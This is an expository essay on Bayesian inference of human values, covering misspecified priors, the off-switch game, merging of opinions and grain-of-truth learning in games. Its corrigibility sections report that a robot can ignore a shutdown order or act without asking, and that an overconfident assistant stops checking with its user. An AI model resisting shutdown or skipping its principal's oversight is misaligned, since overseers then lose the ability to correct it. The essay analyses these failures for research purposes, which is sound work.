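# Misspecified priors, hypothesis classes and observation models in value inference

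## Learning what people value by Bayesian inference

Value inference is the attempt to work out what a person wants from what they do, such as buying something, demonstrating a task, giving a rating or pressing an off switch. The aim is to infer an objective, which is a function that scores outcomes or actions by how good they are for that person. Machine learning researchers mostly call this a reward function, and they use the term inverse reinforcement learning for inferring an agent's reward function from its behaviour. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, relate the idea to revealed preference in economics.

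Researchers study value inference partly because hand-written objectives can fail badly. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) repeats a textbook example in which a vacuum robot, rewarded each time it cleans up dirt, does best by dumping the dirt and cleaning it up again. A machine that treats its objective as unknown, and human behaviour as evidence about it, need not lock in such a mistake. Whether it avoids one depends on how it uses the evidence, and the standard account of how to do this is Bayesian.

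A Bayesian learner starts with a hypothesis class, the set of candidate objectives to which it gives any probability at all. The prior is the probability it gives each candidate before the evidence comes in. The observation model is the assumed probability of each piece of behaviour or feedback, given an objective; statisticians call this the likelihood. When a piece of behaviour d arrives, Bayes' rule turns the prior into a posterior:

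P(θ | d) = P(d | θ) P(θ) / Σ P(d | θ′) P(θ′)

Here θ is a candidate objective and the sum runs over the whole class. The learner then takes the action with the highest expected value, which is the action's average value across objectives, weighted by their posterior probabilities. The observation model matters more here than in most statistics because nobody observes human values directly, as Steinhardt and Evans stress in an essay. Every conclusion about those values therefore depends on an assumption about how they affect behaviour.

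### One choice, two candidate objectives

Suppose a booking assistant considers two possible objectives for a traveller, saving time and saving money. Based on past customers, it assigns a prior of 0.3 to time and 0.7 to money. It then sees her choose between a fast, expensive train and a slow, cheap one. In its observation model, a traveller picks the train that suits her objective with probability 0.8.

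This is a small case of the Boltzmann-rational model, in which the probability of an action is proportional to exp(β × value), where β sets how reliably the person picks the better option. The odds of one action over another therefore grow exponentially with the difference in their value. With β = 1, odds of four to one correspond to a difference of ln 4, or about 1.39.

The traveller takes the fast train.

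| Objective | Prior | Probability of fast train | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Save time | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.24 | 0.63 |
| Save money | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.14 | 0.37 |

Dividing each product by their sum, 0.38, gives the posteriors. The assistant must then book her a flight. Compared with a cheap flight with a stopover, a direct flight is worth 10 to a time-saver and −8 to a money-saver. Before the train journey, the direct flight had an expected value of 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 8 = −2.6, so the assistant would have booked the stopover. After the journey, the expected value is about 3.4, so the assistant books the direct flight.

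Suppose the example is correctly specified: three in ten travellers want to save time, the rest want to save money, and both groups choose wrongly one time in five. Then 63% of the travellers who take the fast train want to save time, and the assistant is as uncertain as it should be. That uncertainty also gives it a reason to ask. If the traveller would answer truthfully, the assistant would book direct only for those who want it, so asking first has an expected value of 0.63 × 10, or 6.3. This is 2.9 more than booking at once.

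### The promised protection

Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning models value learning as a game between a human and a robot. Both receive the human's reward, which depends on a parameter θ that only the human knows. Both know the prior from which θ is drawn. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that some optimal pair of strategies depends only on the current state and the robot's posterior over θ, so the robot can discard the rest of the history. They also found that the human may do best by accepting less reward now to teach the robot more. Researchers now tend to call these assistance games. *AssistanceZero* (2025) describes one with about 10^400 possible reward parameters, whereas several earlier games had around ten or fewer. Both players still know the prior in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026).

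The best-known result in this line concerns shutdown. In the game of Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, a robot can take an action worth an unknown amount U to the human, switch itself off for a value of 0, or propose the action and wait while the human decides whether to press the switch. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, works through an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. A robot thinks a hotel booking is worth somewhere between −40 and 60 to its user, with all values equally likely. Booking at once is worth 10 on average. If the robot asks, the user approves with probability 0.6, and the booking is then worth 30 on average; otherwise she declines and gets 0. Asking is therefore worth 18. In general, when the human is rational, the gain from waiting over the robot's best alternative is

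Δ = min { E[U | U > 0] P(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] P(U < 0) }

One term is the good that the human allows, which the robot would forgo by switching itself off. The other is the harm that she prevents, which the robot would cause by acting at once. The gain from asking is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot gives some probability to both a good and a bad outcome. It shrinks as the robot becomes more confident. For example, if the robot thinks the booking is worth between −10 and 90, asking is worth 40.5 and booking at once is worth 40.

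### The premise of a correct posterior

The theorem assumes that the human presses the switch exactly when the action would harm her, and that the robot's belief about U matches the distribution U is drawn from. If the human never errs, the belief can be quite inaccurate, because any belief that leaves both signs of U possible gives the robot a reason to wait. If she can err, such a belief may not be enough.

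Neth supposes that the user's answer misleads with probability ε. For the confident robot, asking is then worth 40.5 − 41ε, and an error rate above about 1.2% makes booking without asking the better choice. For Russell's original robot, asking is worth 18 − 26ε and booking without asking is worth 10, so it keeps asking until the user errs about 31% of the time. With a user who errs 5% of the time, only Russell's robot will ask, purely because the two robots have different priors. The appeal of the off-switch game was that designers would not have to write down the right reward function. Neth replies that the right prior is presumably just as hard to write down, which seems correct for any robot that allows for human mistakes.

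*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) shows that deferring to an imperfect human is never the best choice for a robot with no uncertainty. Overconfidence makes a robot hard to correct, but a robot that is too uncertain is of little use. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculated how much value the robot produces as the spread of its belief varies, and found that it produces the most when that spread equals the spread of the true Bayesian posterior.

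*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) proves a related result for robots that can refuse orders. A robot that acts on the posterior mean of the reward parameters never does worse, in expectation, than one that obeys every order. The robot computes this expectation from its own posterior, so the result is a guarantee about the world only if that posterior is correct. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) makes this condition explicit with a counterexample in which a sign error in the reward function leads the machine to ignore a shutdown order.

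Even when a machine's beliefs are correct, it can be best for it to sometimes act without asking the human. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives the human and the machine different private information. In one of its games, a machine that always waits for a perfectly rational human earns 1 on average, while the best pair of strategies earns 7/4 and has the machine sometimes act without asking. This problem comes from the difference in information, so it would remain even with a flawless prior.

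### Three kinds of error

A posterior can be wrong because of the prior weights, the hypothesis class or the observation model. The booking assistant can illustrate each.

The assistant might give "save time" a prior probability of one in a thousand when the true share is three in ten. The right objective is on its list and its model of human choice is accurate, so only the prior is wrong. Alternatively, the traveller might care about neither time nor money but want a quiet carriage, which the assistant has never considered. Or she might want to save money, which is on the list, but book through a page that shows the fast train first, and often take the first option. The assistant treats her clicks as deliberate choices, so its observation model is wrong.

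The problems with the quiet-seeker and the hurried clicker are both examples of what statisticians call misspecification. A model is misspecified when no hypothesis in it, combined with its observation model, gives the process that produces the data. Jewson (2026), in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, distinguishes this from a badly chosen prior over a sound model. The opposite assumption, that the true process is among the hypotheses considered, is called realizability. Game theorists ask for a grain of truth, meaning positive prior probability on the true process. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on agents that are part of the world they reason about, treats the two as the same property but warns that it is much harder to secure in games, where the process to predict includes other players who are also making predictions.

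### What more data does to each

How fast evidence separates two hypotheses depends on their KL divergence, named after Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler. It is the expected log-likelihood lost per observation by predicting with one distribution, q, when the data come from another, p:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(x) ln [ p(x) / q(x) ]

The sum runs over the possible observations x. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Swapping p and q generally changes its value.

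A traveller who wants to save time picks the fast train with probability 0.8, while "save money" predicts that choice with probability 0.2. The divergence is 0.8 ln 4 − 0.2 ln 4, or about 0.83. Each choice therefore adds 0.83 on average to the logarithm of the odds in favour of the truth, which multiplies the odds by about 2.3. Even from a prior of one in a thousand, eight or nine choices typically make "save time" as probable as "save money". *Embedded Agency* gives the general reason, which is that a Bayesian learner's total prediction loss exceeds that of any hypothesis in its class by at most the logarithm of one over that hypothesis's prior probability. Here that limit is 6.9 however many journeys follow, so the effect of the bad prior is bounded while the evidence keeps growing. A prior of exactly zero is equivalent to leaving the objective out, because no evidence can raise it.

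Suppose the quiet-seeker takes the fast train 70% of the time, because its carriages tend to be quieter, and the money-saver with the misleading page does the same. The assistant sees identical data from both. The divergence from the true process is about 0.03 for "save time" and 0.58 for "save money", so on average each choice favours "save time". After twenty choices, fourteen of them fast, a learner that began with probability 0.3 on "save time" and 0.7 on "save money" gives odds of about 28,000 to 1 that the traveller wants to save time. More choices push the odds higher, since a misspecified posterior tends to concentrate on the hypothesis with the smallest divergence from the truth. Jewson makes the general point that more data reduces the influence of the prior but generally cannot remove the effect of a misspecified model.

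The assistant now books direct flights for the money-saver, each worth −8 to her. It also no longer has a reason to check, because the expected gain from asking has fallen from 2.9 after one train journey to about 0.0003 after twenty, which even the slightest inconvenience would outweigh. The assistant's doubt had protected her, and updating removed that doubt without correcting the error. This error is not always harmful. If the quiet-seeker also likes direct flights, the assistant's bookings suit her even though it is wrong about what she values.

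### Identifiability is a separate matter

Hypotheses are identifiable when they predict different data, so that enough data can separate them. Suppose the assistant adds a third objective, "spend as little time as possible sitting down", which also predicts the fast train with probability 0.8. The odds between this and "save time" stay at their prior value, however many train choices the assistant sees. Nothing is misspecified here, and the true objective may well be on the list. These choices cannot separate the two objectives, but a different kind of choice, such as one between a fast train with seats and a fast train with standing room only, might do so at once.

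Skalse and Abate treat this ambiguity as a basic feature of inverse reinforcement learning, because several reward functions usually fit the same behaviour. For the standard models of behaviour, they find it harmless while the machine uses the inferred reward in the environment where it learned it, but they cannot guarantee this in a new environment. For deference, ambiguity is the milder problem. A learner that cannot tell which of two objectives is right still has a reason to ask when the best action depends on the answer.

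The two problems can also combine. Suppose the assistant considers different strengths of preference, including a mild wish to save time that would lead someone to take the fast train exactly 70% of the time. For the money-saver with the misleading page, this hypothesis has a KL divergence of zero from the true process because it gives the exact distribution of her train choices. The model is therefore no longer misspecified by the statistical definition. The hypothesis is still wrong about what she wants, and testing how well it predicts those choices could not reveal the mistake.

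## When different priors come to agree

The booking assistant could recover from a badly chosen prior after a few train journeys. In 1962 the statisticians David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved, more generally, that two Bayesian learners with different priors who see the same data will come to make the same forecasts, provided their priors meet one condition. If the result held for values as well as forecasts, designers would have little reason to worry about the prior.

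### The Blackwell–Dubins theorem

A learner's prior over objectives and its observation model together assign a probability to every possible sequence of observations, which gives the learner's predictive distribution. For example, suppose a user takes the fast train with probability 0.8 if their objective is "save time" and 0.2 if it is "save money". An assistant with a prior of 0.3 on "save time" and 0.7 on "save money" expects the fast train on the first journey with probability 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.38.

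Let P and Q be the predictive distributions of two learners over infinite sequences of observations. Q is absolutely continuous with respect to P if every event with probability zero under P also has probability zero under Q. This means P's learner never rules out anything that Q's learner considers possible, although the two may disagree enormously about how likely it is. These events include some that no finite amount of data could settle, such as "in the long run, she takes the fast train 70% of the time".

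The disagreement after n observations is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two learners give to any event A in the whole future:

dₙ = sup over A of | P(A | x₁, …, xₙ) − Q(A | x₁, …, xₙ) |

This is the total variation distance, which runs from 0 for identical forecasts to 1 for complete disagreement. QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, a lecture from an online economics course, states the theorem this way. If Q is absolutely continuous with respect to P, then dₙ tends to 0 with probability one under Q. This is called "almost sure" convergence, and it allows exceptions with total probability zero. If P is also absolutely continuous with respect to Q, the same holds under P.

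Suppose an informed assistant gives "save time" a prior of 0.3, a sceptical one gives it 0.001, and both give the remaining probability to "save money". They watch someone who wants to save time and takes the fast train four times out of five.

| Journeys | Informed assistant: "save time" | Sceptical assistant: "save time" | dₙ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.300 | 0.001 | 0.299 |
| 5 | 0.965 | 0.060 | 0.905 |
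| 10 | 0.999 | 0.804 | 0.196 |
| 15 | 1.000 | 0.996 | 0.004 |

Here dₙ equals the gap between the two probabilities for "save time", because the two objectives predict different long-run shares of fast trains. The gap triples before it closes, because the informed assistant is convinced long before the sceptical one. The theorem allows the gap to widen at first, and QuantEcon constructs a case in which the first observation raises the expected distance from 0.200 to 0.233.

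### Why forecasts merge

The proof follows the ratio of the probabilities that the two learners gave to the data so far:

Zₙ = Q(x₁, …, xₙ) / P(x₁, …, xₙ)

If the data come from P, the expected value of the next ratio always equals the current one. A process with this property is a martingale, and a martingale that never falls below zero converges to a finite limit Z with probability one.

Absolute continuity adds two facts. At every stage Zₙ is the expected value of Z under P, given the data so far, and Z is positive with probability one under Q. By Bayes' rule, Q's forecast is P's forecast with each possible future reweighted by Z/Zₙ. The distance between the two is therefore

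dₙ = E_P[ |Z − Zₙ| | x₁, …, xₙ ] / (2Zₙ)

The numerator shrinks to zero while the denominator approaches a positive number, so the forecasts merge.

If Q is the informed assistant and P the sceptical one, the ratio settles at 0.3/0.001, or 300, when the traveller is a time-saver. The informed assistant gained this advantage by predicting better early on. Once the ratio settles, the two assistants predict further journeys equally well.

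### Priors that rule things out

The condition can hold in only one direction, as in this example adapted from a QuantEcon exercise about coins. A narrow learner thinks the traveller's long-run share of fast trains lies between 0 and 0.5, with all values equally likely. A broad learner allows anything between 0 and 1. The narrow learner's predictive distribution is absolutely continuous with respect to the broad learner's, but not the reverse. Here dₙ is the broad learner's probability that the share exceeds one half. If the true share is 0.3, dₙ falls to 0 and the learners come to agree. If the true share is 0.7, dₙ rises to 1, because no data can move the narrow learner above one half. At the outset, the narrow learner is certain that they will agree, while the broad learner gives agreement a probability of one half.

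Learners whose priors do not overlap may never come any closer to agreement. If one learner is certain that the share is 0.30 and another is certain that it is 0.75, dₙ starts at 1 and stays there, even though their forecasts for the next journey differ by only 0.45.

If Q is the true process, the theorem also shows when a learner's forecasts will merge with the truth. It is enough for the prior to contain a grain of truth, meaning that it gives the true process a weight w above zero. Then P(A) is at least w × Q(A) for every event A, so anything that might really happen has positive probability under P. A prior spread smoothly over a continuum doesn't meet this condition. The broad learner gives probability zero to a share of exactly 0.65, and if that is the true share, the distance between its forecast of the whole future and the truth is always 1. Yet its forecast for the next journey still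 converges to 0.65, which is usually all that a booking assistant needs. *Compatible measures and merging* (1996) studies a weaker kind of merging that concerns only the near future, and Kalai and Lehrer applied merging to players who learn about one another in repeated games.

### No guaranteed speed

The theorem does not give a rate of convergence. QuantEcon compares two learners estimating how often a coin lands heads. The sceptic's initial estimate is 0.11 and the optimist's is 0.89. In a simulation of 80 coins drawn from the sceptic's prior, the average dₙ was 0.49 after 500 tosses and still 0.30 after 2,000. Agreement was slowest for coins that land heads less than 0.4% of the time, a range to which the optimist's prior gives almost no weight. The learners' forecasts of the next toss agree much sooner, differing by only 0.014 after 500 tosses.

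The wait also depends on how much the hypotheses' predictions differ. Suppose "save time" gives the fast train a probability of 0.80 and a rival objective gives it 0.79. The KL divergence is then about 0.0003 per journey, and a traveller who wants to save time would need about 22,600 journeys to overcome a prior of one in a thousand. The theorem applies here as it does to the case in the table, but few travellers will make that many journeys.

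### Agreement about behaviour without agreement about values

If the two objectives make exactly the same predictions, the wait never ends. Suppose P(d | θ₁) = P(d | θ₂) for all possible data d. By Bayes' rule,

P(θ₁ | d) / P(θ₂ | d) = [P(d | θ₁) / P(d | θ₂)] × [P(θ₁) / P(θ₂)] = P(θ₁) / P(θ₂)

The odds between the objectives stay at their prior value for ever.

This applies to the earlier pair of objectives, "save time" and "spend as little time as possible sitting down". Suppose one assistant favours the first objective by nine to one, and another favours the second by the same odds. Their forecasts are identical from the first journey, so dₙ is always zero. But when each has to choose between a one-hour train with a seat and a ninety-minute train with standing room only, they book different trains, and nobody could tell from the traveller's earlier choices which assistant is right.

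This does not contradict the theorem. Nielsen and Stewart, in *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting*, state it for complete evidence, meaning observations that eventually settle every event about which the learners have beliefs. Observing a traveller's train choices eventually settles questions about those choices, but it need not settle what the traveller values. The same algebra applies when one hypothesis explains a choice by what a person wants and another by a bias.

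Belot (2013), in *Bayesian Orgulity*, describes someone who hears only the results of coin tosses and must work out both the coin's bias and whether it is a nickel, a dime or a quarter. Belot notes that Bayesians do not generally expect to succeed at such problems. A designer who judges an assistant by its forecasts could miss such a failure, because two assistants with perfect forecasts may have opposite beliefs about what the traveller wants.

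Shared evidence can drive beliefs about values further apart. Suppose one assistant gives probability 0.7 to the traveller caring about comfort and 0.6 to her caring about quiet, while a second gives 0.3 and 0.4. Both treat the two as independent. They then learn that she cares about both or about neither. The first assistant's probability for each rises to 0.42/(0.42 + 0.12), or about 0.78, while the second's falls to about 0.22. The gap remains unless later evidence bears on comfort or quiet. *Bayesian Polarization* (Danenberg, 2025) characterises the public signals that can produce lasting polarisation on every issue at once, and finds that they include evidence that the issues are aligned.

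### When a prior covers everything and still fails

A natural safeguard is to choose a prior that does not rule out any region of the hypothesis space. A hypothesis is in the support of a prior if the prior gives positive probability to every neighbourhood of it, however small. A prior has full support if every hypothesis is in its support.

Full support is enough for simple problems. In 1963 the statistician David Freedman studied repeated, independent trials with unknown probabilities. Belot reports that Freedman showed that if there are finitely many possible outcomes, the posterior converges to the true hypothesis exactly when the prior's support includes it. A choice between a fast and a slow train has two outcomes, so an assistant whose prior gives positive probability to every interval of possible shares for the fast train will find the true share.

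With infinitely many possible outcomes, full support no longer guarantees that a learner will converge on the truth. Freedman showed that for any two hypotheses θ₀ and θ₁, there is a prior with θ₀ in its support, meaning that it puts positive probability on every neighbourhood of θ₀, whose posterior concentrates on θ₁ as data accumulate when θ₀ is true. This can happen even though the hypothesis class contains the truth and the observation model is correct.

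This happens because a neighbourhood in Freedman's setting contains hypotheses that give similar probabilities to a chosen finite list of outcomes. These hypotheses can still differ greatly on the infinitely many remaining outcomes, and one that makes a rare outcome far too improbable loses a lot of log-likelihood when that outcome occurs. Hypotheses near the truth in this sense can therefore have a large, or even infinite, KL divergence from it, so a prior can put weight on every neighbourhood of the truth and still put too little on hypotheses that predict nearly as well as the truth.

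Freedman proved in 1965 that, in a topological sense of "typical", the typical prior for this problem has full support and yet fails at typical hypotheses. Some priors always succeed, but a designer has to choose them deliberately. In 1986 Persi Diaconis and Freedman studied a more ordinary problem, estimating the centre of a set of measurements when the distribution of the errors is unknown. They showed that with a Dirichlet process, a standard prior over distributions, the posterior can converge to the wrong centre.

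Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan (2015) explain in *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference* that when a finite number of parameters describes the hypotheses, the posterior generally converges on the truth if the prior has full support and suitable regularity conditions hold. In infinite-dimensional classes, whether it converges depends on subtle details of the model and prior. A reward function with ten unknown weights is a finite-dimensional case. A learner that allows any reward function over a continuous range of outcomes may be an infinite-dimensional one, so its designer cannot vouch for the prior just by checking that it has full support.

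One response is to change the update rule. Bayes' rule can be written as a compromise between fitting the data and staying close to the prior, with a KL divergence as the penalty for moving away. That penalty can be infinite, which is why a Bayesian can never give positive probability to a hypothesis whose prior probability is zero. *Rates of Convergence of Generalised Variational Inference Posteriors under Prior Misspecification* (Mildner, Giampouras and Damoulas, 2025) replaces it with a bounded penalty, which enough data can always outweigh. Under the paper's conditions, the resulting posterior concentrates on the best-fitting hypotheses whatever the prior. This method cannot choose between objectives that fit equally well or find one that is missing from the hypothesis class.

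### The dispute over "washing out"

Philosophers ask whether results like these answer the old complaint that Bayesianism makes scientific conclusions depend on personal starting points. The usual defence is that priors matter less as evidence accumulates. In 1963 Ward Edwards, Harold Lindman and Leonard Savage suggested that people call empirical research objective partly because initially divergent opinions merge.

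This defence needs absolute continuity. In *Bayes or Bust?* (1992), the philosopher John Earman considers the idea that agreement about what has probability zero helps to define a scientific community. Nielsen and Stewart object that this idea assumes the agreement the theorem was supposed to explain, and Shaffer (2008) doubts that communities with shared beliefs exist in any epistemically interesting sense. Nielsen and Stewart also argue that rationality does not require absolute continuity. In large enough spaces, every prior gives probability zero to some possibilities, and there is no single distribution with respect to which all the others are absolutely continuous.

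They then work out what happens without it. Any distribution P can be split into two parts relative to Q:

P = δPᵃ + (1 − δ)Pˢ

Pᵃ is absolutely continuous with respect to Q, while Pˢ gives probability 1 to some event to which Q gives probability 0. Suppose that the evidence is complete and that Q can be updated on any finite evidence to which P gives positive probability. Nielsen and Stewart prove that P then gives probability δ to merging with Q, and 1 − δ to dₙ tending to 1. The proof treats the data as coming from Pᵃ with probability δ and from Pˢ otherwise. In the first case, the Blackwell–Dubins theorem applies. In the second, Q still gives that event probability 0, whatever the evidence.

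For the broad learner facing the narrow one, δ is one half. The result also implies that P can assign probability one to merging only if it is absolutely continuous with respect to Q, and *Merging and testing opinions* (2014) also proves that this condition is essentially necessary. Nielsen and Stewart conclude that consensus is an artefact of a strong and poorly motivated assumption. That seems right about guaranteed consensus, but their formula also shows that violating the assumption can have very little effect. If the events that Q rules out have a total probability of one in a million under P, then P assigns polarisation a probability of only one in a million.

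The words "almost surely" are also disputed. Earman called them "a rug under which some unpleasant facts are swept". The probability is the learner's own, so the theorems show only that a Bayesian is certain of reaching the truth, not that the Bayesian will reach it.

Belot turns this into an objection to Bayesianism. Suppose an agent sees an endless sequence of zeros and ones, one digit at a time, and must judge whether the whole sequence is periodic. Any finite stretch fits either answer. Suppose too that the agent is open-minded: whatever it has seen so far, some further digits would raise its probability of "periodic" to at least one half, and others would lower it below one half. An adversary can then choose digits that raise and lower the probability in this way forever, so the agent never settles on an answer. Belot proves that the sequences with this effect are topologically typical,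 yet the agent gives them a total probability of zero. Any open-minded method, Bayesian or not, faces the same difficulty. Belot objects that a Bayesian must be certain of avoiding it, and this certainty is the "orgulity", an old word for pride, in the paper's title.

*Pride and Probability* stresses that Belot's sense of "typical" is topological rather than probabilistic, and a topologically large set of sequences can be very unlikely to occur. For instance, a fair coin almost surely produces a non-periodic sequence, and the agent would have no trouble with most such sequences if its prior gave fair tossing some weight. Belot's result therefore gives little reason to expect a learner to fail in practice, but it does show that the learner's own confidence isn't evidence that it will succeed.

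Another reply is to give up countable additivity, the rule that the probability that at least one of countably many mutually exclusive events occurs is the sum of their probabilities. Without this rule, a Bayesian may doubt that their beliefs will converge to the truth. *Deceptive Credences* (2020) argues that the supposedly more modest beliefs proposed by Elga and by Nielsen and Stewart are deceptive rather than modest.

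Huttegger, in *Bayesian Convergence to the Truth and the Metaphysics of Possible Worlds*, argues that most of Belot's worries disappear if convergence is understood as a claim about learning from an arbitrarily large but finite number of observations. This reading is also more useful for building learners, since no learner sees an infinite sequence. The central question is then how many observations are needed, which the Blackwell–Dubins theorem leaves open.

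## Agents that must model each other

The traveller in the earlier examples chooses her trains without considering what the booking assistant believes. Her behaviour may be complicated, but it doesn't depend on how the assistant learns, so a designer can hope to include it in the hypothesis class. If she instead picks trains partly to influence the assistant, her behaviour does depend on how it learns, and the assistant has to model someone who is modelling it. Game theorists studied this problem in the 1990s, when they asked whether players who learn about one another will reach an equilibrium.

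### Learning to play an equilibrium

*Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (Kalai and Lehrer, 1993) studies players who play the same game infinitely many times. A strategy gives the probability of each action after every possible history of play. Each player knows their own payoffs, has a prior over the other players' strategies, and picks the strategy with the highest expected payoff. In a Nash equilibrium, every player's strategy is a best response to the others.

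Kalai and Lehrer proved that if each player's prior contains a grain of truth, the players learn to predict future play and eventually play almost as they would in a Nash equilibrium. The players' forecasts become nearly accurate through the merging that Blackwell and Dubins described, so a player who responds optimally to these forecasts is responding almost optimally to what the others actually do.

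The condition can hold in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, each player gains by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Suppose each player believes that the other will cooperate until some unknown round, or until someone defects, and will then defect for ever. The best response is a strategy of the same kind, because it pays to cooperate until the other player seems likely to defect soon. The players end up cooperating for ever or defecting for ever. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) point out in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* that this is fragile, because if the players also consider "tit for tat", which starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move, the best response is no longer in the class of strategies they consider.

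### Best responses outside the class

The grain-of-truth problem is to find a rich class of strategies that always contains a best response for a player who is unsure which strategy in the class an opponent will use. An example from Nachbar's 1996 working paper on prediction in repeated games shows why this is difficult. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. The matcher wins if the coins match, and the mismatcher wins if they differ. Suppose each player assigns a probability of one third to the other always playing heads, one third to the other always playing tails, and one third to the other tossing a fair coin every round.

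None of these three strategies is a best response to such beliefs, because none uses what the player learns. A matcher who sees heads in the first round should expect more heads and play heads from then on. One best response for the matcher is therefore to copy the opponent's first move in every later round, and one for the mismatcher is to play the opposite of that move each time. If both open with heads, the game goes as follows.

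| Round | Matcher plays | Mismatcher plays | Matcher's forecast of heads | Mismatcher's forecast of heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Heads | Heads | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | Heads | Tails | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| 3 | Heads | Tails | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| 4 | Heads | Tails | 0.50 | 0.94 |
| 5 | Heads | Tails | 0.50 | 0.97 |

After two rounds the matcher has seen one head and one tail, and only the fair-coin hypothesis is consistent with both. She is now certain that her opponent is tossing a fair coin, although he plays tails every time from then on. She loses every round from the second onwards and has no reason to change, since all actions are equally good against a fair coin. Whatever the opening moves, exactly one of the two players ends up in this position.

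Adding the two copying strategies to the class doesn't solve the problem, because the best response must then allow for opponents who copy, which makes it more complicated than anything in the enlarged class. The players can't consider every possible strategy either, because no prior allows a player to learn to predict them all. For any forecasting rule, there is an opponent who always takes the action to which the rule gives a probability of one half or less, so the forecast is wrong by at least one half in every round.

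### Two impossibility results

In *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, Nachbar (1997) formalised this difficulty as a theorem. The theorem concerns "neutral" sets of strategies, which don't build in an equilibrium from the start. A neutral set doesn't depend on the payoffs, treats all players alike and all actions alike, and includes trivial variants of its members, such as the same strategy with heads and tails swapped. For every randomising strategy in the set, there is also a deterministic one that uses only actions the randomising strategy might take. For example, the set of all strategies that a finite program can carry out is neutral.

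In matching pennies, for any neutral set of strategies, no beliefs let both players learn to predict every pair of strategies in the set and also find a best response within it. The same holds for rock-paper-scissors, and for any game without a weakly dominant action if the players care little enough about the future. In matching pennies, any deterministic strategy s loses every round to some strategy s′. If s is a best response to a player's beliefs, she must think s′ so unlikely that she could never learn to predict it. But neutrality puts at least one such s′ in the set she is supposed to be able to predict. Randomising doesn't help, because if a random strategy is a best response, so is every deterministic strategy it mixes. *Beliefs in Repeated Games* (Nachbar, 2003) extended the result to a weaker condition on the diversity of beliefs.

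Nachbar's theorem shows that open-mindedness alone doesn't guarantee that players will learn to predict each other, but it doesn't show that learning will usually fail. Kalai and Lehrer require players to predict only the strategies actually in use, and players whose beliefs already match an equilibrium can do this. Much of the coordination that learning was supposed to explain must therefore already be in place when play begins.

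Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, removed all restrictions on beliefs and learning rules, but made the players unsure of each other's payoffs, as they would be if the prizes were an ice cream and a bag of chips. They added a small random amount to each payoff, drawn once from a continuous distribution. If the game is close enough to matching pennies, then for almost all payoffs at least one player never learns to predict the other, and play never settles near a Nash equilibrium.

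The reason is easiest to see for players who care only about the current round. If both could predict each other and neither randomised, one of them would want to switch, so at least one must be randomising. A perfectly rational player randomises only when both actions have exactly the same expected payoff. For example, if player B expects heads with probability 0.127, B randomises only if B's four payoffs satisfy one exact equation. Payoffs drawn from a continuous distribution satisfy any given equation of this kind with probability zero. Only countably many histories could produce such an equation, so the probability that the payoffs satisfy at least one of them is also zero. Foster and Young's full proof also covers players who plan ahead.

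This result depends on perfect rationality, since a player must take the better action even if it is better by only a billionth. Foster and Young's later paper, *Learning, Hypothesis Testing, and Nash Equilibrium*, relaxes this requirement. In its model, players respond almost optimally to a current hypothesis, test it often against recent play and replace it when it fails. As a result, they play close to equilibrium most of the time.

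### A class that contains its own best responses

Neither result rules out a large class that contains its own best responses, and Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein constructed one. If two programs try to predict each other by simulation, the first simulates the second simulating the first, and so on without end. In their construction, programs instead query an oracle, a hypothetical device that takes a program and a number p and returns 1 if the program outputs 1 with probability greater than p, and 0 if that probability is less than p.

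The program being asked about may also consult the oracle, which can create a version of the liar paradox. For example, a program could ask whether it is more likely to output 1 or 0 and then output whichever the oracle says is less likely. Any fixed answer would be false. But the oracle is allowed to answer at random when the probability is exactly p, which is one half here. If it answers by tossing a fair coin, the program outputs 1 with probability one half, so the answer is consistent. An oracle that is consistent in this way for every program is called reflective.

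The class consists of every environment that a randomising program with access to this oracle can generate. These programs can be listed, so a prior can give each of them positive weight. The learner's own forecast, which averages over the list, is again a program of this kind. To choose between actions α and β with expected values V(α) and V(β), on a scale from 0 to 1, the learner writes a program that outputs 1 with probability

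(V(α) − V(β) + 1) / 2

and asks the oracle whether this exceeds one half. The answer picks out the better action, and if they tie, either will do. The best response is therefore also in the class, and a learner can give positive probability to opponents who reason exactly as it does.

*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) explains how the construction avoids both impossibility results. The class is not neutral in Nachbar's sense, because some of its random strategies have no deterministic counterpart in the class. Foster and Young's argument requires payoffs that can be any real number, whereas the payoffs here must be computable. The oracle can also influence the learners' forecasts enough to make the values of heads and tails exactly equal.

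The main drawback of reflective oracles is that no program can compute one. Leike and colleagues proved that at least one is limit computable, meaning that a program can produce a series of guesses that converges on the right answers. The program extends a partial table of answers while the table stays consistent and backtracks when it doesn't. Its output never shows how close the current guess is. The construction therefore shows that unlimited mutual modelling is coherent, but it isn't a practical method.

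Wyeth and colleagues, two of whom co-wrote the 2016 paper, also found that it had not fully stated or proved a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's problem. They supplied one by constructing a strategy ζ in the class that works as a prior over all the others. For every strategy π in the class, there is a constant c > 0 such that ζ gives each course of play at least c times the probability that π gives it. Players who use ζ to forecast their opponents, and respond optimally, approach a Nash equilibrium in any computable repeated game whose payoffs they know. In matching pennies, players who care little about the future end up choosing heads with probability close to one half, although a Bayesian never has a positive reason to randomise.

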